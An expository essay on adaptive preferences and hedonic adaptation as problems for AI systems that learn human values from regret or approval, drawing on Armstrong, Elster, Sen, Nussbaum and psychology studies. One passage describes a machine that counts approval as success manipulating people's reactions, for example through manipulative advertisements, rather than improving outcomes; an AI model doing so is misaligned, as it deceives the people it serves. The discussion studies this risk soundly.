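# Adaptive preferences and hedonic adaptation as problems for learning values from emotions

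## Reading a person's values from their emotional reactions

Adaptive preferences are preferences that people form or change to fit the options open to them. Hedonic adaptation is the weakening of an emotional response to a lasting change in circumstances, such as a pay rise or an injury. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long argued over both, because they make contentment an uncertain sign that someone's life is going well. The problem also matters to artificial intelligence researchers who want machines to learn what people value instead of working from goals that a programmer writes down. One suggestion is that the machine should treat regret as reliable evidence that something went against a person's values, and approval as reliable evidence that it went well. An emotional reaction used this way is called an emotional anchor.

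### Why behaviour is not enough

Most attempts to learn values start from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's actions and infers a reward function, a numerical description of how much the person values each outcome. To do this, the program needs some model of the planner, the more or less rational process that turns the person's reward function into behaviour. A perfectly rational person does whatever brings the most reward, so the program can infer their values fairly directly from their actions. Real people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs, and the planner contains all of their biases as well as all of their good sense.

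Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, illustrate the difficulty with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. Both explanations fit her call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

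Watching Alice play other hands would settle the matter for most onlookers, but only because they bring many assumptions of their own. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without such assumptions, no amount of watching helps. For any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Without assumptions, then, even a program that already knows what the person would do in every situation can't infer the reward function. Whatever the program then does on the person's behalf, the result under some candidate reward function will fall short of the best achievable by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

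Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner also cannot solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, some of the simplest accounts of a person are absurd. In one, the person values nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, they value each action for its own sake at the moment they perform it, and so never make a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account would be longer than these, and support this with qualitative arguments. Even without that conjecture, any sensible account has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and is reliably wrong about how to get it. A learner that relies on simplicity therefore cannot tell whether Alice is a competent player who wants money or a hopeless one who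 wants to lose it.

Economists who infer preferences from choices face a milder difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even when people plan correctly, their choices are consistent with many reward functions, unless the researcher restricts in advance what those people might value. For example, adding a reward for entering a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it doesn't change what people choose. These reward functions all lead to the same choices, so picking the wrong one does little harm. But if the person may be irrational, the candidates include both a reward function and its opposite.

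*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes one way around the problem, which is to give people tasks whose reward the researcher already knows and learn from these how people err. This suits driving, where everybody agrees that hitting an obstacle is bad, but it helps less with learning what a person wants from life, because nobody knows the answers in advance.

Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so choosing among them requires an assumption that cannot be derived from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People evidently make such assumptions all the time, since they judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree. The remaining problem is deciding which assumptions to give a machine.

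### Regret as a normative assumption

Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017 that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward function. He meant the ordinary emotion people feel when something turns out differently from what they wanted, not the technical quantity in machine learning, which measures how far a result falls short of the best possible one. He later explained that he singled out regret because it marks a gap between what a person's mental model of a situation led them to expect and what then happened. It therefore gives an outsider some information about that model.

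His example is a gift. A person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and afterwards declares either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". This person says "happy" after a sword and "unhappy" after an iPhone. Their reward function has four weights, any of which can be negative:

- α is how much more they value the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much they value saying "happy" over saying "unhappy", whatever the gift.
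- γ is the extra value of saying "happy" after a sword.
- δ is the extra value of saying "happy" after an iPhone.

Armstrong treats the declarations as acts of speech with no meaning of their own, and he allows only two planners, a fully rational one and a fully anti-rational one that always picks the worst action available. A rational person who says "happy" after getting the sword cannot be worse off for saying it, so β + γ is at least zero. The same person says "unhappy" after getting the iPhone, so β + δ is at most zero. For an anti-rational person, both inequalities are reversed. None of this constrains α, because the person never chose the gift. We therefore cannot tell from their words alone which gift they prefer, and four kinds of person would speak this way.

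| Planner | Prefers | Wants to | Compatible with the regret assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | Tell the truth, and does | Yes |
| Rational | iPhone | Lie, and does | No |
| Anti-rational | Sword | Lie, and fails | Yes |
| Anti-rational | iPhone | Tell the truth, and fails | No |

Under the regret assumption, unhappiness with the iPhone shows that the person values the sword more, so α must be at least zero. This rules out two of the four hypotheses. The anti-rational lover of swords remains possible. This person wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but lies so badly that the truth comes out. The remaining ambiguity hardly matters if the learner only has to choose the gift, because the sword is the right answer either way, but it matters a great deal if the learner goes on to interpret the person's other actions.

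Armstrong proposes observing what a person does when they can raise or lower their chance of getting a sword. If they pursue the sword and then say they are happy with it, their behavior fits the rational reading. If they avoid it and then say they are happy with it, their behavior fits the anti-rational reading. Someone might still be rational about getting things and anti-rational about discussing them, but this mixed planner takes longer to describe, so over many repetitions a preference for simple explanations starts to count against it. That preference helps little by itself, but somewhat more when combined with the assumption about regret.

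On Armstrong's account, the assumption is part of what defines the reward function, not a means of finding one that exists independently. It therefore can't be checked against data. One can only ask whether people would consider it a good definition, and his answer was a half-hearted yes. A person who thanks a beloved but formal relative for a present may only be polite, or may be talking about another gift. How far to believe an expression of regret depends on context in complicated ways, and a learner that needs a complicated theory of context loses most of the help that simplicity had begun to give. The assumption also doesn't suit everyone, since a person who regrets every choice reveals nothing by regretting a particular one.

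Armstrong also warned that regret must be combined with other assumptions, or the result would be merely "a regret-minimiser". Such a machine would score equally well whether a person had missed nothing or had never found out what they missed.

Armstrong later widened the proposal to other emotions and to narratives, the stories people tell about themselves. He began with anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, which nearly everyone counts as a bias. In a second version, the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented buyers offer more. In a third, the participants also know that the exchange will be made public. The buyers' behaviour may be the same each time, but Armstrong would call it a bias in the first version, something in between in the second, and perfectly rational in the third. People care about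 being insulted in public, but not about a random number. He suggested that designers first identify the emotions and narratives that people take seriously, then train a system to recognise them, and only afterwards let it interpret what people say about their values. He conceded that the system would still be learning from human answers, and that different people and cultures would draw the lines differently. By 2019 he had a full research agenda. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, presents it as one in which people build in the assumptions and definitions and the machine does most of the inferring.

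The original proposal groups "feelings and expressions" of regret together, and Armstrong acknowledged that he was blurring the two. To identify the feeling itself, he thought, one could ask people which expressions of regret are genuine, or look for correlates of the emotion in the brain and body. Engineers have since tried something like the second approach on small tasks. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), robot controllers learned from feedback that a decoder extracted from people's brain signals, recorded by electroencephalography (EEG). Late in training, the controllers for several of the people performed about as well as controllers that received a frequent, explicit reward, even though the decoding was only moderately accurate. But the people were reacting to how a robot moved in a task where the researchers knew the ideal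 path, and there is no such path against which to compare a person's reaction to a job or marriage.

### What "satisfied" can mean

When a person says that they are satisfied, they may be describing how they feel at that moment, or giving a rating because someone asked for one. They may also mean that they would choose this outcome over the alternatives, or that they endorse it and would still do so after reflecting on the relevant facts. These meanings often agree, but when they differ, a learner that relies on the word "satisfied" will make mistakes.

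Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock, and he gasps and snatches his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, even though his feelings when using them differ sharply.

People with ordinary memories show a subtler version. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, 32 participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed by one degree. The longer trial added half a minute of discomfort, yet 69 per cent chose to repeat it rather than the shorter one, including 17 of the 21 whose pain clearly eased towards the end. Participants seem to have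 judged each trial by its worst and last moments and given almost no weight to its length, although most could state the lengths correctly. In unpublished experiments, people who chose between descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always picked the short one. Choosing to repeat the longer trial therefore went against what participants had felt at the time, and probably against what they would have endorsed on inspection. These were brief episodes in which people sat passively, so the exact pattern may not carry over to years of a life.

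Rating one's life as satisfactory means judging it good enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) notes that a person's values may leave largely open where "good enough" begins. A cancer patient might be more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he now views it with gratitude and fortitude in mind, and still believe he is worse off. Both judgements could be correct. The OECD's guidelines on measuring subjective well-being (2025) separate reflective evaluations of life from feelings, and both from a sense of meaning and purpose. Considered endorsement requires more than any of these measures capture. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, whose view the encyclopedia summarises, holds that happiness amounts to well-being only when it is informed and autonomous, a person's own response to the life they really lead.

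Felt approval is the momentary satisfaction a person feels with an outcome, as distinct from the words or clicks that report it. Treating it as an emotional anchor means inferring what the person values from that feeling.

Even if a learner could read felt approval perfectly, without distortion from politeness or faulty memory, the feeling might have adapted to a bad outcome. People can stop wanting what they cannot get, which the philosopher Jon Elster called "sour grapes" after the fable of the fox. They can also get used to a loss until they no longer regret it, even though the loss remains. Someone who gave up on swords long ago might be sincerely happy with an iPhone, and the learner would record a preference for iPhones. Because the reaction helps define what the person values, reading more of their reactions would not reveal the mistake.

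The other problem arises when the learner acts. A machine that counts approval as success can either improve the outcome or change the person's reaction to it, and changing the reaction may be easier. Critics raised this worry early on about Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness. Armstrong and Mindermann give a mild and familiar example in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it.

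## How people stop wanting what they cannot have

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and walks away saying they were sour anyway. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to question the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how far people get what they want. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if somebody bars him from the vine, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he only thinks so because he is convinced he will never eat them, and Elster argues that this makes it hard to use his preferences to justify barring him.

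A learner that relies on regret would go wrong here too, since the fox feels none.

### Elster's mechanism

Elster calls what happened to the fox adaptive preference formation. It starts when a person wants something but comes to believe that they cannot have it, which makes wanting it painful. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, which summarises Elster's account, describes this pain as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash with each other or with the facts. A process that the person is unaware of then lowers the value they place on the thing, and the pain fades along with the desire. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, quotes Elster's description of this process as "purely causal" and as happening "behind the back" of the person. The fox believes he has noticed that the grapes are sour, but he never decided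 to stop wanting them.

Economists usually separate what people want from what they can get. Let X be all the options a person can think of, and let S be the feasible set, the options they can obtain. A preference ordering, ≿, ranks everything in X, and the person chooses the highest-ranked option in S. Removing an option from S may change what they choose, but it does not change ≿. Mongin (1991) explains in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that a "thin" theory of rationality builds on this model, while a "broad" theory also covers whether the person's beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. He says Elster approaches the broad theory through small, deliberate departures from the thin one.

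We can write adaptive preference formation as a departure of this kind. The ordering now depends on the feasible set, so ≿ becomes ≿ₛ:

- When S contains grapes and berries, the fox ranks grapes above berries.
- When S contains only berries, the fox ranks berries above grapes.

When the fox can reach only berries, he eats them whether or not he prefers grapes. An observer who sees only what he eats therefore cannot tell whether his preferences have adapted. His preferences adapt to what he believes he can get, so he would also stop wanting grapes if he wrongly believed the vine was too high to reach.

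Some numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that grapes are worth 8 to the fox and berries are worth 3. Define his regret as the value of the best option he can think of, minus the value of what he gets:

regret = max v(x) − v(what he eats), where x ranges over everything in X.

While he still wants the grapes, his regret is 8 − 3 = 5. Once he rates them at 2, the berries he is already eating are the best thing he can think of, so his regret is 3 − 3 = 0.

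| The fox's state | Value of grapes | Value of berries | What he eats | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the grapes but cannot reach them | 8 | 3 | Berries | 5 |
| Has gone off the grapes | 2 | 3 | Berries | 0 |
| Has taught himself to love berries instead | 8 | 8 | Berries | 0 |

His regret has disappeared, but his meal is the same and he enjoys it no more than before. Being barred from the vine is no loss to him by his present ranking, but a loss of 5 by his earlier one. The fox also lowered his rating of the grapes further than he needed to, since a rating of 3 would have been enough to remove his regret. Elster thinks adaptation tends to "overshoot" what a person's circumstances require.

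### Changes that look similar

Elster distinguishes sour grapes from several other ways that people's wants can come to match their circumstances. The most obvious is learning. A fox who tastes a fallen grape and finds it bitter has a good reason to prefer berries, so it would be odd to say his preference has merely adapted.

Elster's test for telling adaptation from learning is to see what happens when the option becomes available again. If someone lowers the vine and the fox wants grapes again, his preference had depended on what he could get. If he learned from experience that grapes are bitter, lowering the vine should make no difference. The test is useful because it requires no access to the fox's mind, but it does require someone to change what he can get. It can also give the wrong answer, because a person who gave up on something decades ago may have formed habits around its absence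 and may not want it even when it is available. An unchanged preference might therefore come from learning or from an adaptation that has lasted too long to undo. This matters for the cases that made adaptive preferences a concern in development economics, where Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum wrote about people who grow content in severe deprivation.

People who know that some options are closed to them may also deliberately set out to want what they can have, which Elster calls character planning. This involves a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, whereas Elster attributes sour grapes to "drives". He says planners usually raise the value of what they can get, while adaptation usually lowers the value of what they cannot. In the table, the fox who teaches himself to love berries ends up with a meal worth 8, and the fox who goes off grapes ends up with a meal worth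 3, although neither feels any regret. Elster opens his chapter with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through the desire itself, rather than through an illusion about the grapes.

In the fable, the fox stops wanting the grapes because he cannot reach them. Precommitment reverses this, because a person restricts their options to suit what they already want. Ulysses, for example, had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive.

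Manipulation differs because another person brings about the change. If a crow who wants the grapes for herself persuades the fox that he hates them, the fox values them just as little, but not because of his own discomfort. Elster warns against assuming manipulation whenever someone benefits from other people's resignation. Rulers may benefit when their subjects stop hoping for more, but that does not mean the rulers caused it.

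The fable leaves open whether the fox's wants have changed. He says that the grapes are sour, which is a belief about the grapes. He might still love sweet grapes as much as ever and have wrongly convinced himself that these are sour, in which case tasting one would correct him. Or he might know that they are sweet and no longer care for sweet grapes. Either change would remove his regret, but only the second would change what he values.

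Some people react to a restriction by wanting the forbidden thing more. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive, and psychologists call the reaction reactance. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) treats resistance and rationalisation as divergent responses to policies that constrain people's freedom.

### Colburn on covert influence

Elster thinks sour grapes is bad for people because it undermines their autonomy. He struggles to define autonomy, however, and settles for treating it as "a mere residual", whatever remains after we set aside the desires that irrational mechanisms have shaped. Colburn objects that this is circular, because sour grapes is one of those mechanisms, so we need to know what is wrong with it before we can define autonomy.

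Colburn also argues that Elster never clearly distinguishes sour grapes from character planning. Elster suggests that sour grapes is a purely causal process, but character planning presumably has causes too. He suggests that sour grapes is unconscious, but most people come to want food or sleep unconsciously, and nobody thinks that hunger threatens autonomy. Distinguishing the two by whether a drive or a meta-preference shapes the desire seems more promising, but Colburn raises a counterexample from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance, a higher preference has shaped a lower one, just as in character planning. But the change hardly seems autonomous, because her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society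 that offers little to independent women.

Colburn instead defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. The person must be disposed to endorse their values if they reflect on them, although they need not actually reflect. Their reflection must also be independent, meaning free from influences that would mean they were not deciding for themselves.

He then argues that covert influence destroys this independence. An influence is covert when it explains a person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. His main example, from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream. If asked why, they would presumably say that ice cream is delicious, but an outside observer would mention the advertisements. Someone who finds out about the advertisements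 may still want ice cream, but the explanation changes. Either they have their own reasons for wanting it, or they regard the desire as a craving they would rather not have.

The fox fits this description. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, when the real explanation is that he cannot reach them. He could not accept that explanation and still believe the grapes are sour, because he would see that he had no other reason to think so. Character planning is different because the planner knows their options are limited and responds to those limits openly. The planner can even use covert methods, provided they choose them openly. Colburn's footnote imagines someone who fails to change their own wants and deliberately hires an expert in covert persuasion to do it.

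This account explains why questioning the fox would be of little use, since he would sincerely give a wrong answer. It also gives a reason to distrust his contentment that does not depend on how good or bad his life is. But Colburn acknowledges that the argument will persuade only people who accept his view of autonomy and think autonomy matters. Philosophers also disagree about whether adaptation alone is any reason to discount a preference.

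### Experiments on unattainable and newly imposed outcomes

Psychologists have tested whether people revalue outcomes in this way. Earlier research had found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between how likely people think an event is and how desirable they rate it, but these might reflect wishful thinking, where people expect the things they already want. To find out whether wants follow expectations, researchers have to change people's expectations and see whether their wants change too.

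*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports an experiment conducted in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. The researchers approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University, and gave each of them one of five forecasts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Everyone then rated how desirable each man's election would be for them on a nine-point scale. Republicans rated Bush lower when his chances looked worse, and Democrats did the same with Gore (the "sour grapes" of the title). Republicans also rated Gore higher when he looked likely to win (the "sweet lemons"). Democrats showed a weaker trend in the same direction for Bush, just short of statistical significance. People with no party allegiance showed neither pattern, which suggests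 that people adjust their view of an outcome only when they care about it.

The forecasts also told people how popular each candidate was, so some participants might have been following the crowd. In their second study, Kay and colleagues therefore asked 203 Stanford students about a change in tuition fees. Each student read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a fee increase or decrease, which was either very large or very small. Students rated both large increases and large decreases as more desirable when the change was more likely. Likelihood did not affect their ratings of small changes.

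Kay and colleagues do not report a standardised effect size, but their test of whether likelihood mattered more for large changes implies that this difference accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings left unexplained by their other factors. The manipulation was fairly weak, however. In a separate group of 183 students, raising the stated chance from 20 to 80 per cent raised perceived likelihood only from 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale. Students also still preferred fee decreases to increases, so their change of heart was much smaller than the fox's, which reversed his ranking. Both studies asked people to judge how desirable a future outcome would be, which is closer to wanting than to feeling, and neither measured how happy anyone was when the outcome arrived.

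Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied what happens on the day an expected change takes effect. She began with San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 the following week, and the later group viewed the ban more favourably. Two small groups of different people could easily differ for other reasons, so this is weak evidence by itself.

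In her second study, 248 smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law was about to prohibit it. She asked them again either two days before the law took effect or two days after. Those asked before it took effect gave much the same estimates as they had the first time, but those asked afterwards now recalled doing less of their smoking there. Laurin suggests that the later group had adjusted their memories to make the law seem less of an imposition. The study measured what people remembered doing, so it is only indirect evidence about what they wanted.

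The third study is the most convincing, since Laurin registered her plan in advance and followed the same people over time. She surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, in the week before his inauguration, and in the three days after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, participants were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the inauguration as before it. The shift appeared among people who had wanted another candidate, and whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. The association's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) adds that it also appeared among those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. This makes learning a less likely explanation, although people do not always notice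 what has influenced them. Laurin was measuring attitudes, and people can view a president more favorably without feeling happier.

There seems to be no published direct replication of the 2002 experiments. Kay and colleagues drew partly on system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to defend existing social arrangements, and also on cognitive dissonance theory. There are reasons to be cautious about research in both areas. According to FORRT's replication database entry *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, two Japanese experiments published in 2026 failed to find the effects that Kay and other colleagues had reported in a different study in 2005. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) defend a failed replication of another well-known dissonance experiment and find that studies in the field are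 often too small and rarely follow open-science practices. These problems don't refute the election and tuition results, but they make an independent replication more valuable.

*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, 2020) reports the six experiments that come closest to the fable, with 1,304 participants in total. Folk wisdom holds that failure may make success look more attractive, but also that it may make people decide they never cared, as Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* explains. In five of the experiments, the researchers randomly told participants that they had done well or badly on a practice round of a cognitive test. The other experiment gave feedback on academic performance. Participants then predicted how happy they would be if they later did extremely well. Those who had received negative feedback expected to be less happy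 than those who had received positive feedback.

Sjåstad and colleagues also measured how happy participants felt when they went on to receive a top score. Those who had first heard that they were doing badly were just as happy as everyone else, even though the early failure had lowered their predictions of how much they would enjoy success. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals*, also used intelligence tests and asked about anticipated happiness, in two experiments with 350 and 407 participants. They argue that the mechanism depends on how much a failure threatens a person's view of themselves.

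If the fox were like these participants, he would predict that grapes would be worth 2 to him, but enjoy them at 8 if he got some. He would have changed his beliefs about the grapes but kept his taste for them. His reaction to eating a grape would then be much better evidence of what he values than his lack of regret at missing one. But most of these participants had lived with their failure for only a few minutes, so the experiments cannot show whether someone who gave up hoping years ago would still feel the same enjoyment.

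## Satisfaction among people who live in deprivation

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, wrote about people who have had far longer to adapt than the participants in these experiments, such as a labourer who has been poor since birth or a woman who has eaten less than her brothers since childhood. Sen argued that such people often learn to want little and to enjoy the little they have, so a happiness survey may not show how badly off they are. If he is right, a learner that relies on felt approval will make some of its worst mistakes about the people who most need help.

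### Sen and Nussbaum on small mercies

Utilitarians judge how well a person's life is going by how happy that person is, or by how far they get what they desire. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) lists several reasons why deprived people might do well on either measure. They may be used to inequality, not know that society could change, have given up hope of anything better, or accept the existing order as legitimate. Sen thinks it makes good sense for people with such beliefs to take pleasure in "small mercies" and to want only what seems possible, because this saves them from constant disappointment. They may therefore differ from Elster's fox, who fooled himself about the grapes.

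People who are satisfied despite deprivation are still hungry or ill. Sen suggests that well-being depends on what a person is able to do or be, which he calls their capabilities. Examples include being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame. He counts the ability to be happy as a capability too, but he objects to using happiness to measure all the others.

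Some anthropologists had questioned whether the idea of personal welfare applies in every society. They said that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer in terms of her family. Sen takes this observation seriously but does not think it makes the idea of her welfare meaningless. Women's perceptions vary even within traditional societies, and can change sharply when women take paid work or when gender becomes a political issue. He adds that inequality often lasts because the people who lose by it come to accept it.

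Sen uses bargaining theory to explain how this happens within a household. A couple gain by cooperating, but they have to divide the gains. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that maximises the product of the two people's gains, each measured against what that person would have if cooperation broke down. Sen argues that a person whose idea of her own interests takes little account of her well-being will tend to get a worse deal.

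He gives no formula for this, but a simple example shows how it could work. Suppose a wife and husband have 10 units of food to divide, and both would have nothing if they failed to agree. Let w be her share and h be his. If each cares only about their own share, Nash's solution maximises

w × h, where w + h = 10,

and each gets 5 units. Now suppose she counts each unit that her husband eats as worth a third of a unit to her, while he still thinks only of himself. The solution then maximises

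(w + h/3) × h,

which gives him 7.5 units and her 2.5. She needs as much food as before, but she gets half as much because she sees her interests differently. On Sen's account, then, a person's failure to complain can be a cause of her deprivation as well as a result of it.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose approach resembles Sen's, listed central capabilities as a basis for political principles. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) acknowledges that women over the ages have not wanted some of these capabilities for themselves, and that many still do not pursue some of them. Such women may see nothing unjust in going without. According to LibreTexts' summary, Nussbaum holds that their preferences are the product of injustice, oppression, ignorance and unreflective habit, and concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

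This can seem paternalistic, since it means overriding what women seem to want for their own lives. Nussbaum partly answers this objection by arguing that governments should make capabilities available and let people decide whether to use them. But LibreTexts points out that a woman may have an option and wrongly believe that it is unavailable to her, or that she shouldn't take it. An outsider who respects her decision may then mistake the effects of her upbringing for a free choice.

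### Four reasons for not complaining

Suppose a woman eats after her husband and sons, gets less food than she needs, and tells a visitor that she is satisfied with her meals. Weighing her might show that she is underfed, but not why she says she is satisfied.

She may have lowered her aspirations. She knows that other women eat better and may once have wanted to eat better herself, but has stopped hoping for it. If the visitor described how other women eat, she would learn nothing new. Elster's test of making the option available again would reveal more, although she might take a long time to believe that the change would last.

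Or she may not know that women in other households eat with the men, or that her tiredness comes from hunger. In that case she hasn't given anything up, because the alternative has never occurred to her. She could change her mind quickly if she learned these things and came to see the alternative as possible for someone like her.

Or she may resent the arrangement but fear that her husband will punish her for saying so. Sen warns that outsiders easily underestimate threats within a household, because many are implicit and exist alongside love and concern. She might give a very different answer in private to a visitor she trusted. This is the only one of the four cases in which she says she is satisfied but does not feel it.

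Finally, she may really enjoy her meals. The food may be good, and she may like the quiet after everyone else has finished. Her pleasure would then vary with the food, and she could describe what she liked about it. She might also welcome a larger helping, since she can enjoy a meal without getting enough to eat.

| Reason for her answer | In private, to someone she trusts | When she hears how other women eat | When she can safely have a full share |
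|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered aspirations | Still says she is satisfied | Little change | May gradually start to want it |
| Ignorance of alternatives | Still says she is satisfied | May become dissatisfied | Likely to want it once she sees it as possible |
| Fear of complaining | Says she is dissatisfied | Little change, as she already objects | Takes it |
| Real enjoyment | Says what she enjoys | May want more and still enjoy what she has | Probably takes it and enjoys that too |

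A person may fit several rows at once. Someone who is afraid to complain may eventually find it easier to stop wanting anything different, and someone with few hopes may still love her food. The distinctions matter because a learner that read a person's feelings accurately, instead of relying on her words, would detect her fear but would not correct for her low aspirations or ignorance.

### Illness that people do not report

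Sen drew much of his evidence from health, where researchers can compare what people say about their health with how long they live. In one of his examples, from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, widows reported much less ill health than widowers. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) describes a survey carried out that year in the Bengali village of Singur as India's first survey of public health. It would be surprising if the widows had really been better off. The economist Jensen, who has studied the position of widows in India, notes that people often consider them bad luck and make them unwelcome at social events and religious festivals.

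The Bengal comparison is weak evidence by itself. The widows and widowers may have differed in age, and those who survived a famine may have been unusually healthy. Some widows may also have known they were ill but thought it unwise to say so.

Sen made a broader comparison in 2002, which Srinivasan and colleagues quote. Among Indian states, Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest lives, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had short lives, poor schools and poor medical services, but one of the lowest rates of reported illness. People in the United States reported the same illnesses at even higher rates than people in Kerala. Sen inferred that education and good medical care help people recognise illness, while people without them may think a treatable condition is natural.

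This pattern has lasted. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared national surveys from 1973–74 and 2014, Kerala had the highest rate of reported illness both times, in both rural and urban areas, and Bihar was below the national average. But the order was roughly reversed for duration, with reported illnesses having lasted longest in Bihar and other poor northern states and shortest in states such as Kerala. This fits Sen's explanation if people in poorer states mention only long or serious illnesses. It could also mean that people in Kerala get treatment sooner. Kerala's rate of illness may also be high because its people live longer and older people tend to be ill more often.

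Across India, uneducated people report more illness than educated people do. We might expect the reverse if deprived people generally failed to notice illness. Srinivasan and colleagues analysed answers from 2014 about 333,104 people, allowing for age, sex and other characteristics. People with more than 12 years of education had 41 per cent lower odds of reporting a recent ailment than people with no schooling. Among those aged 60 or over, the most educated had 57 per cent lower odds of rating their health as poor. An earlier study by Subramanian and colleagues, which Srinivasan and colleagues review, found a similar pattern in surveys from 1995 to 2004.

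These results do not refute Sen. Uneducated people may be so much sicker that they report more illness even though they overlook much of it. One analysis within Kerala also gives his view some support, since people in the highest-spending households were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than people in the lowest-spending ones. But deprivation evidently does not stop most people from noticing their bad health, although the comparison between states had suggested that it might.

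The surveys can also give a false impression of contentment because one member of each household, usually its head, answered for everybody. People who answered for themselves had 68 per cent higher odds of reporting an ailment than people whose relatives answered for them. Part of this gap may have arisen because ill people were more likely to be at home when the interviewer called. Even so, the data may record a wife as healthy because her husband didn't know about her illness or didn't mention it.

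Even where people do overlook illness, this is evidence that they are unaware of it, not that they have learned to want less. A man in Bihar might be as distressed as anyone if a doctor told him he could have avoided years of pain. Sen also allows that a person's own view sometimes deserves priority. Having a headache or feeling sick is part of being ill, so it would be odd for a doctor to overrule a patient about whether it hurts, though the patient has no such authority over whether they have an undiagnosed infection.

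### Aspirations among British teenagers

There is clearer evidence that hardship affects what people aim for. *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets* (Burchardt, 2009) used the 1970 British Cohort Study, a long-running survey of people born that year, which recorded their educational and occupational aspirations at 16. Teenagers from more disadvantaged backgrounds were less likely to aspire to further education or a professional job. According to LibreTexts, past deprivation also strongly influenced whether those who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so.

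The researchers interviewed participants again at 26. According to *Practical reason in hard times*, a draft paper that discusses Burchardt's results, participants with more modest aspirations were more likely to have achieved them. If we judged these young adults by whether they had met their own goals, some of the most disadvantaged would seem to be doing well. Burchardt therefore argues that we should consider the options people had when they formed a goal, as well as the options they have when they pursue it.

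Low aspirations may also help to keep people disadvantaged. What Works Wellbeing, a British organisation that publishes evidence on well-being, reports that teenagers' aspirations in a separate cohort, born in 1958, predicted their education and occupations as adults. This correlation may exist only because teenagers are good at predicting their own chances. But if aspirations do affect what people later achieve, someone who takes low aspirations at face value and helps people to achieve nothing more could prolong the disadvantage that shaped those aspirations.

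None of this shows that the teenagers were content. A girl who plans to work in a shop may still wish she could be a doctor. Others may have had good reasons to leave school, such as wanting to earn a living or stay near their families. Burchardt's results also do not show that anyone first wanted a professional career and then stopped wanting one, which Elster's account of sour grapes requires.

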